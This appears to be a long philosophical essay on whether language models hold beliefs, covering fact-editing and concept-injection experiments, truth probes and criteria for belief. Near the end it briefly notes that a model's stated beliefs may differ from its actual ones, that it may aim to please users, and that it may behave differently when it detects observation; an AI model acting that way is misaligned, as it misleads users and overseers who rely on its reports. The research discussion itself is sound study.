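The problem may be the definition rather than the length of the log. Chalmers described dispositional attitudes as typically inactive but able to become active, without saying how much work the system may do to activate them. His definition therefore does not distinguish believing a claim from believing something that implies it. A model that has stored the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru would also believe, in the same sense, that either Lima is the capital of Peru or the moon is made of cheese. Audi separates these cases by distinguishing dispositional beliefs from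 dispositions to believe.

With a network, at least, researchers can measure the work of inference. They could count as beliefs only what the model can produce in one pass through its layers, without writing down intermediate steps. But a model with more layers would then have more beliefs than a shallower one that had stored the same facts. Representationalists met the same difficulty when they tried to say how quick an inference must be to count as easy. The objection does not affect a log of occurrent attitudes.

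Chalmers's division between weights and activations also puts some dormant information in the wrong place. Suppose a user mentions that her flight leaves from gate 12 and then asks for a pancake recipe. The gate number is in the earlier text and in the activations the program saved when processing that text, not in the weights, and the model can retrieve it in later steps if she asks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this arrangement with the theory that people keep things in mind through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. While the model writes the recipe, the gate number is as dormant as anything in the weights, but it is lost when the conversation ends.

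### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The best-known attempt to find where a model stores a fact dates from 2022. As Chalmers describes it, Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Restoring the activations just before the output worked, as expected. So did restoring certain activations in a middle layer, which suggested that this layer was important for retrieving the fact.

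Researchers can then edit the weights of the middle layer until the model outputs "Rome" instead of "Paris". Some of the edited model's related answers also change to match, such as that people who want to see the tower should fly to Rome. This is better evidence than a single changed answer that the edit changed something like a belief.

The edit does not spread as far as a change of mind would. Chalmers reports that the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would think of it when asked about Roman towers, at least after a hint. The method also seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

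A successful edit also does not prove that the middle layer held the old fact. The tracing experiment shows where the information passes while the model is using it, and an edit shows which weights can change the answer. A postal worker can send a letter to the wrong city by changing its label at a sorting office, even though nobody wrote the letter there. To use tracing as evidence of where the model stores the fact, researchers would have to show that edits work better at the layers tracing picks out than at other layers.

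A functionalist can accept that the fact has no single location, because a state spread across many layers can still have the causal role of a belief. The same goes for the sleeper, whose engram may involve neurons in several parts of her brain. The lack of a single location matters more to someone who thinks of a belief as a stored sentence, since a stored sentence should be usable whether the cue is its first part or its last.

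### Facts a model does not state

The failure with "Rome has a tower called" resembles that of the students who remembered a word only when they saw the name of its category. A model may store information that it can retrieve only with certain cues. If so, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model has not stored the right one.

Suppose a model keeps answering "Cusco" when someone asks for the capital of Peru. Researchers could offer it a list of cities, which might prompt it to answer "Lima". They could also train a truth probe on other questions and apply it to "Lima" and "Cusco". If the probe scored Lima higher, the model would have encoded something about the correct answer that it did not state. Researchers would need to rule out simpler explanations, such as the probe having learned to give higher scores to cities that appear often in the training text.

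Even a convincing result of this kind would leave representationalists and dispositionalists as divided as they are over the drugged mice, because the model would still say "Cusco" when asked and advise anyone visiting the Peruvian government to fly there.

Developers sometimes try to remove information from a finished model by training it further, a procedure they call unlearning. Some of that information has later come back, which suggests that the training blocked access to it without erasing it. But if later training included the information, the model may have learned it again. The evidence that the information was there all along is better if it returns after training on unrelated material, or if the model relearns it much faster than it first learned it.

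### Reporting an inserted concept

A language model cannot directly inspect its weights, just as the woman cannot directly inspect her stored memory of Lima. So if models can introspect at all, they can report only their active states.

It is hard to test this by conversation, since models have read countless descriptions of people looking into their own minds and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put known concepts into the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. To find the activations for a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

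v = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

He then added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model was answering. The prompt had stated that researchers might inject "thoughts". A prompt for the same kind of test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also states that they will do this on half of the trials.

Lindsey counted a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it might have started talking about dust and inferred from its own words that a thought had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no false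 alarms in 100 trials, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

Lindsey tested whether the injection had merely made the model more inclined to say yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about dust. When he changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of trials.

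In some trials, the model failed to detect an injected concept that was affecting its words, much as an active unconscious state affects a person. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then corrected itself. People also sometimes learn what is on their minds by hearing what they say.

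Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, forced it to answer "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It normally replied that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations *before* the forced answer, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. The model's reply thus depended partly on a record of its earlier states, which a researcher could falsify to mislead it.

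These experiments support the conclusion that some reports by some models depend on the state reported, and that this dependence doesn't come from the model reading its own words. Lindsey acknowledged that the mechanism might be shallow, perhaps a detector for unusual activations, and he did not show directly that the model represents its own state *as* a thought. He could not check a model's further claim that an injected concept felt like an intrusion. He also inserted single concepts, so a model that reported "dust" was not reporting a belief about dust.

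### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the active states that a model can report, rather than inserting a state and asking for a report. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

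where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand samples of text. Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights that convert the last layer's activations into scores for each token, gives a ranked list of the words that h disposes the model to say. The averaging matters because a state may push the model towards a word in one peculiar context. They wanted states that make a word sayable in general, should the occasion arise.

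They call the part of the activations that a few of these words can describe the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, yet it seems to have most of the influence on what the model reports. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another by altering its activations. The substitute was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials when they altered only the J-space part of a concept, and on 5% when they altered the remainder, which contains about 93% of the concept's variation.

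The J-space also contains reasoning steps that the model never writes down. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space along the way. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such problems, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the list at successively later layers. At least in this case, this answers the worry about Chalmers's definition, because researchers could see the model compute the total rather than retrieve a stored belief that it is 49.

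Some active information stays out of the J-space. The researchers showed the model passages with lines of about the same length and asked it to continue them. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing any number in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear in the J-space. The model answered 46 for one passage, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

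The uncounted line is the closest thing to an active unconscious state found in language models so far. It guides what the model does without being in a form that the model can report. It is more like the flight-booker's belief about Lima than like blindsight, because a question is enough to make it reportable. The evidence that it was not reportable beforehand is limited, because the method finds only concepts that have a single-token name and may miss others. An empty list therefore doesn't prove that the concept was absent, just as a classifier that detects nothing doesn't prove that a volunteer's neurons have stopped firing.

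A reportable state can also be idle. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was in the J-space whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model report that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish even after the swap. On the causal reading of "active", the label was not active in that task, and some other representation of the language guided the writing.

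It is unclear whether the model needs the J-space to answer "Lima". Gurnee and colleagues list one-step recall among the tasks that don't require it, and when they suppressed the strongest J-space contents, the model's scores on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions hardly changed. But when it had to answer trivia questions in its own words, its score fell below that of a smaller model. Perhaps, as with people, picking out a familiar answer is easier than producing one, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

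The J-space also falls short of what Chalmers wanted to log. It contains reportable concepts, but a belief, conscious or unconscious, needs a whole claim and an attitude towards it. The words "Lima", "Peru" and "capital" might all appear in the J-space, but the list would be the same whether the model was asserting that Lima is Peru's capital, denying it or wondering about it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the contents as a loose collection and cannot show how they fit together.

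Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. His account is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

### Reportable is not the same as felt

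Both sets of experiments investigate *access consciousness*, a philosophers' term for information being available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They don't show whether language models have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and Lindsey says that his results do not directly bear on it. Whether access is enough for phenomenal consciousness is in dispute.

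When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space and asked a model to narrate its stream of consciousness, it wrote fluently but in a flat, mechanical style, with far less talk of feeling. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe someone opening a letter from a friend who had been silent for years. The J-space evidently helps the model write about anyone's experience. A novelist can do that without having the experience, so the result does not bear directly on whether the model has experiences of its own.

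The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, draw a bolder conclusion. According to the theory, the brain has a *global workspace* of limited capacity that makes information available to many specialised systems at once, and being conscious of something is just having it enter this workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find much the same organisation in the J-space and say that Claude has many of the ingredients that would indicate some degree of consciousness on a functionalist view. They also note that, unlike a human, Claude has no body and nothing like the brain's spontaneous activity at rest. Because a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections, they doubt that it has any sense of continuing from one conversation to the next.

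They answer critics who say that all this leaves out experience by arguing that the problem will dissolve once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, and that talk of a missing ingredient often conceals a belief in something non-physical. This answer comes from their theory, not from the experiments. A critic can think that experience depends on the biology of the brain without believing in anything non-physical, and can accept every result about the J-space. Searle could accept those results too, but would still ask whether anything in the model could become conscious.

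### Is the model only a library?

A library also stores the claim that Lima is the capital of Peru, and anyone who can use the catalogue can retrieve it, but the library doesn't believe it. Perhaps a language model also stores claims without believing them, and only makes them easier to retrieve.

A library can hold texts that contradict one another, such as an atlas and a pamphlet arguing that the earth is flat. A language model can likewise explain why the earth is round and, on request, argue that it is flat. Storing a claim in retrievable form is therefore not enough for believing it, in a model or anywhere else. This is a good objection to the view that a model believes whatever researchers can retrieve from it.

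The comparison with a library is less successful against a functionalist, who asks what the system does with the claim. Correcting one book leaves every other book in the library unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the representation of one country for another, such as France for China, while the model was completing sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. In a set of tests that also covered months, animals and numbers, the same kind of exchange produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. No book has a part that many lines of reasoning draw on in this way. The edited Eiffel Tower fits the library comparison better, because the edit changed the model's travel advice but not its answer to the question about towers in Rome.

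Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity for this and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training material. A library can only return what somebody has put there. With a good librarian it could also answer new questions, and one could say that the librarian is the one with the beliefs. A running model has no separate librarian, because the same weights hold the information and determine what the model does with it.

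The library objection is strongest against the idea that the file on the disk has beliefs. If someone printed all the weights in books, the books would contain everything in the file, but few people would say that the books believed anything about Peru. It would be strange if storing the same numbers magnetically made the difference.

A defender of dormant beliefs in networks could answer that a printed description of the sleeping woman's brain would not believe anything either, and that this casts no doubt on her beliefs. That is true, but her brain will itself produce the thought of Lima when she wakes, whereas a computer has to copy the numbers out of the file and calculate the answer. A model that is already loaded on a computer and ready for a question is a better counterpart to the sleeper.

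## Do interpretability experiments find beliefs inside language models?

The woman's friends could test how sure she is that Lima is the capital of Peru by offering her a choice between a dollar if it is and a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. Choosing the first bet would show that she thinks Lima is more likely than not to be the capital. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this test doesn't work on a language model, because nobody can pay it and it may not care about money. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some feature of the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output.

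Some critics think the search for beliefs in language models is hopeless because developers train the models to predict text, not to find out what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that a system can track the truth as a means to something else. Evolution favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. Whether any language model does so is a question for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks.

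### How a truth probe works

A truth probe learns from sentences that a researcher has labelled true or false. In its simplest form, it takes the model's activations h at one layer, often for the last token, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w contains one number for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Suppose h contained only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training had produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a score of about 0.88. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same. We can picture w as a direction, and a sentence scores higher the farther its activations lie along it.

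An accurate probe might have learned to work out the answers itself. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes this check for probes that predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe like the one above was right 32% of the time. An "attention probe", which can combine activations from many tokens, was right 88% of the time. When trained on random labels, the attention probe was right only 28% of the time, which was no better than chance.

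The researchers concluded that the attention probe was reading information out of the model rather than doing extra computation. The check with random labels makes it unlikely that the probe could score well on any labels it was given. It is weaker evidence that the probe did no extra computation, because random labels give a probe no rule to learn. The gap between 32% and 88% also shows that when a simple probe fails, the model may still contain the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

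### Looking for truth without labels

Labels limit a researcher to claims whose truth she already knows. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that avoids them. It pairs each claim with its denial, such as x⁺, "Lima is the capital of Peru", and x⁻, "Lima is not the capital of Peru". Even a researcher who knows nothing about Peru knows that exactly one of these is true. Training therefore looks for a probe that makes the following loss small:

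[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared difference penalises the probe if its two scores don't add up to 1. The other term penalises it for being undecided, since otherwise a probe could achieve a loss of 0 by giving every sentence 0.5. If the probe gives the claim about Lima 0.9 and its denial 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the loss is 1.45.

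The formula has no term for truth. A probe that gave every truth 0 and every falsehood 1 would have a loss of zero, so the researcher still has to find out which end of the scale stands for truth. More seriously, a probe would also have a loss of zero if it detected some other property that exactly one sentence in each pair has. Suppose a novel is set in a Peru whose capital is Cusco. In the novel, "Lima is the capital of Peru" is false and its denial is true, so a probe that detected truth in the novel would have a loss of zero. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one sentence from each, and every choice has a loss of zero although only one picks out all the truths.

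With a very large number of pairs, a linear probe could not make every such choice, but it could still track any property that flips under negation and that the activations encode along some direction. One such property is whether the sentence contains the word "not". Researchers can remove that shortcut by subtracting the average activations for each group of sentences, but this does not remove subtler shortcuts, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

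Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites them for the point that a probe is especially likely to find something other than truth when truth is not the most salient feature of the text. It might, for example, find another person's opinion. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models a text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Capable models answered "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the world, so they must distinguish the two somewhere. On matters where Anna has an opinion, negating a claim reverses whether she believes it, just as it reverses whether the claim is true. A probe trained without labels could therefore detect Anna's view of the cup instead of the truth.

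### Why negation defeated the early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Burns and colleagues' method and that of Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled sentences. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes had been accurate on the original datasets, which contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would get 50% if half the sentences were true. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences.

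Later research suggests one reason. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found two directions related to truth. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other is sensitive to whether the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, the activations contain one number for whether the whole sentence is true and another for whether it would be true without the word "not":

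| Sentence | Whole sentence true? | True without "not"? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is the capital of Peru | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cusco is the capital of Peru | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cusco is not the capital of Peru | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lima is not the capital of Peru | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Either number works equally well on the first two sentences, so a probe trained only on those may add the two numbers together. It will then sort affirmative sentences perfectly and negated ones not at all, even though the model encodes the truth of all four. This can't fully explain the failures, because some of the failing probes were trained on data that included negated sentences. But it shows that a probe can fail because the researcher chose poor training sentences, even when the model represents truth. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark later found a clear linear separation of truths from falsehoods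 in sufficiently large models.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers had been testing for too little. They proposed that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that the representation mostly match the facts on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. A direction that tracked how formal a sentence sounds would fail, because falsehoods can sound as formal as truths. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on lies could have false beliefs that fit its evidence. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

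Researchers can test for accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties. For example, "Lima is the capital of Peru" is true, but it is also easy to check online and accepted by experts. To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers would need sentences that experts are wrong about, and nobody can supply many of them.

Coherence requires the representation to treat related sentences consistently. If a probe gives "the cup is to the right of the dog" 0.9 and "the dog is to the left of the cup" 0.3, it is not measuring a belief about where the cup is. The scores should also roughly obey the laws of probability. If a probe gives each of two claims 0.8, it should give their conjunction between 0.6 and 0.8. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes an intervention to test coherence, in which researchers moved a premise along the supposed truth direction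 and checked whether the score of a related hypothesis changed in the right way. If moving "Lima is the capital of Peru" towards falsehood also lowered the score of "Peru's president works in Lima", the direction would be behaving more like belief than an accidental correlate of truth normally would. But coherence alone cannot pick out truth, because a novel's story can be perfectly coherent.

Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across different subjects. A representation fails this test if truths lie in one direction for sentences about cities and in a different one for sentences about plants. Marks and Tegmark found weak evidence of such a failure, since the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this criterion is pragmatic. If a model represented truth differently for every subject,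 researchers could not use that representation to discover what the model believes about a new subject, although better methods might make it readable.

That makes uniformity more a condition for measuring beliefs than for having them. Even if the woman's brain encoded geography and arithmetic differently, she would still believe that Lima is the capital of Peru and that 13 is more than 12.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. A representation can be accurate, coherent and uniform and still fail this requirement. For example, a network's activations might record every move in a game of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could compute from those moves which squares were black, even if the network never did. The probe's answers would be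 correct, but they would not reflect beliefs the network had about the board.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the activations that seemed to encode a statement's truth by altering them while asking the model if the statement was true. If the model relies on those activations, its answers should get worse. It is harder to say what else should change. If researchers edit the activations for "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are", but a false belief has no such predictable effect on what the model writes, because an honest speaker and a liar both rely on what they believe and say opposite things.

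*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution about whether models use what they represent. It reviews evidence on how models represent other people's beliefs, like Anna's about the cup. These representations can help cause a model's answers, but their connections to planning actions are brittle and often work only when something in the task explicitly activates the representations. A model's representation of what is true might be better connected to planning, but researchers would have to show this separately.

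### How models do on the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested several language models against all four criteria. They used linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads (the small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones).

Large models did well on accuracy, because their activations strongly distinguished truths from falsehoods. On use, the models' behaviour changed reliably when their activations were pushed along the directions the probes had found. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by testing probes on datasets they were not trained on, and by using probes calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of the sentences they score at 0.8 are true. On uniformity, training on varied data produced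 truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

They take these results to support the claim that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism. The results are the best evidence so far that one kind of representation can meet all four criteria at least partly. They also counter the complaint that researchers look only for accuracy before claiming to have found beliefs.

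As with the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower, the result on use would be better evidence of belief if related answers changed too, such as advice on where to find a Peruvian ministry. The evidence for uniformity would be strongest where a probe works on a subject it wasn't trained on, since training on many subjects favours a direction that suits them all. People are not fully coherent either, so moderate coherence need not count against belief, but nobody has said how much is enough.

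### What makes an activation about Lima?

A representation that meets the four criteria might still not be about anything, in which case it would not be a belief, since a belief has to be about something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) addressed this problem. They took the main philosophical theories of representation that appeal only to physical processes and asked what each requires.

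Informational theories require that an internal state carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given the state and some background conditions. Looser versions require only that the state make *p* more probable. Probes provide direct evidence that a network's internal states carry information. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes identified whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. On the looser versions, at least, many things carry information, including smoke, which has no mind.

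Jerry Fodor also required that a representation help cause what the system does. When Li and colleagues changed the activations that encoded a square, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the real network, unlike the imagined one, uses its representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that other researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote rhyming verse, and found that the rhyming word was active before the model wrote the line leading up to it.

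Fodor's theory also requires representations to interact as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. On this point, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network trained on clock arithmetic, where, for example, 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first the network memorised its training sums, so it got all of those right but most new ones wrong. Much later, it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation, and did well on new sums.

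They also cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on strings of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are processes whose output depends on hidden states. Suppose a machine is permanently in state A or state B, with equal probability. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. If the first symbol is 1, the probability of state A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that the next symbol is 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Mathematicians call the probabilities of the hidden states a "belief state". Shai and colleagues found these probabilities laid out in an orderly way in the networks' activations, along with information about the future beyond the next symbol.

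*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can also read belief states from ordinary language models while they process long strings of this kind. The researchers had to consider whether the models were tracking only their predictions of the next symbol. A linear probe couldn't settle this for the two-state machine in the example, because the chance of a 1 is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of state A, so a probe that can read one can read the other. The researchers tested a process with this feature and correctly found no sign of anything beyond next-symbol predictions, which is a good check on the method. But a "belief state" in this technical sense is only a set of probabilities, and the name alone doesn't show that it is a belief.

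On structural theories, a representation is like a map, whose parts stand in the same relations as the places they represent. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, examples that paired the names of reddish colours with the numbers computers use for them. It could then name blues from their numbers, so it seemed to represent how the colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone may not determine what a representation is about, because several sets of things can have the same structure.

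According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which usually means what natural selection favoured it for. A toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and those states helped its ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions in a similar way, by keeping whatever lowers the loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes during training are not.

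It is harder to determine which function training gives a state. Learning to predict text favours states that track what people write about Peru, which isn't always true. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting what people write, as it plainly is with a physics textbook. But predicting what people write also requires representing their mistakes. We can't use Lima to distinguish tracking the truth from tracking what people write, because nearly everyone who writes about Peru's capital gets it right. Common misconceptions are a better test, because there the truth differs from common opinion.

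Goldstein and Levinstein also mention evidence against rich representation. Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly through a collection of rules of thumb, and some models that learn that A is B fail to answer when asked about B. Goldstein and Levinstein still think language models meet all these conditions, and to a higher degree than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Their conclusion about representation is reasonable, but a model can represent Lima as the capital of Peru without believing that it is, just as it can represent Anna's cup as blue without believing that.

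### Occurrent beliefs without dormant ones

The probe experiments provide less evidence about dormant beliefs than about occurrent ones. A probe needs a running model, so using one is roughly like waking the sleeper to ask her about Lima. A high score doesn't show whether the model retrieved the answer or worked it out. For example, a probe might give "112 is not divisible by 3" a score of 0.95 because the model had just done the calculation.

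Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument that networks have no lasting beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. Since a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, the model seems unable to revise what they store. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still learn from text in a conversation. If a user shows it convincing news that Peru has moved its capital, its activations and answers can change although its weights do not. They suggest that on Helton's view, a model could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones.

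That would make the model the opposite of the sleeping woman, who has a dispositional belief but no occurrent one. But Helton's requirement may be too strict for lasting beliefs. Suppose an illness left the woman unable to form new long-term memories. If she were told that the capital had moved, she would accept the news, forget it within minutes and go back to saying "Lima". Most people would say she never stopped believing that Lima was the capital, or at least that she believed it again once she forgot the news. If they are right, a model's fixed weights don't by themselves show that it lacks dormant beliefs.

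### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein do not think internal representations are enough for beliefs and desires, so they also ask whether models have stable dispositions to act. Interpretationism, as they call a view they attribute to Dennett among others, holds that a system must have both beliefs and desires to have either. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a system whose behaviour served no goals would have no beliefs, however accurately it represented the world.

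Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that language models can't have beliefs because they only produce text. A person whose whole life took place in writing could still have beliefs, and some models now control robot arms. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But Goldstein and Levinstein also note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents they describe start each session afresh, and that training may have given the agents a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of aims.

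Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously the objection that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the variety may come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model's statements may differ from what it believes. The second reply is risky, because almost any answer can look like an attempt to please somebody. Anyone defending it would need to predict which answers the model will give to which users. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive.

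### Must researchers start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think researchers should not start looking for beliefs by matching inner representations to a list of features, and they find these methods too fragile. Researchers tend to look for concepts they already have, and small changes in those concepts can change the result. For example, Othello probes gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A label such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same sentences as "true" but might lead a probe to a different representation.

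Their main objection uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. Suppose the woman believes the taxi to the airport will take forty minutes but plans on an hour, because missing her flight to Lima would be expensive. She accepts that the ride will take an hour without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, fit with the rest of a plan and concern any subject, so a representation of something merely accepted could meet many of the criteria for belief. We have to compare different situations to tell the two states apart, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference.

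Friedman and Duede compare the situation with neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and that biologists must first notice that birds fly. They also described research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce narrower signals. When they tried narrower signals themselves, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history and observing what it does. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

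The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that their example of acceptance calls for a better probing experiment. Researchers could write some prompts that vary the consequences of missing the flight while keeping the evidence about the taxi fixed, and others that vary the evidence while keeping the consequences fixed. If the probe's score for "the ride will take forty minutes" fell from 0.8 to 0.3 whenever the consequences became more serious, the probe would be measuring something like acceptance. If the score stayed near 0.8 while the model advised leaving early, it would look more like belief. The advice alone would not distinguish these cases, because the model would advise leaving early in both. Friedman and Duede are right that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, but that doesn't show the task is impossible.

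Behavioural evidence can be unreliable too. Friedman and Duede grant that a model's stated beliefs may not be its actual ones, that its reports about itself are often misleading, and that it may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Block's machine would pass any conversational test no longer than the conversations on its list. The electric fish research also supports studying both behaviour and internal workings, since watching the fish hunt was useful partly because researchers learned from it what to look for inside them.

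Friedman and Duede do not want researchers to give up interpretability, but they deny that it is the main way to understand models. They think behaviour can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, without settling whether it has mental states. A representationalist who wants to know whether a model has beliefs will still need to examine its internal states. For a dispositionalist, a belief has to show up as a pattern in the model's behaviour, and a probe can at most help explain that pattern.

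## Do language models act on the beliefs they express?

A woman who allows an hour for a taxi ride may still expect it to take forty minutes. To infer her beliefs from her actions, we need to know what she would lose by being late. Decision theorists include this loss in their calculations.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $5, and let p be the probability that the loss would otherwise happen. Without the precaution, the average loss is 5p dollars. With it, the loss is always $1. An agent that minimises its expected loss therefore takes the precaution when

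5p > 1, or p > 0.2

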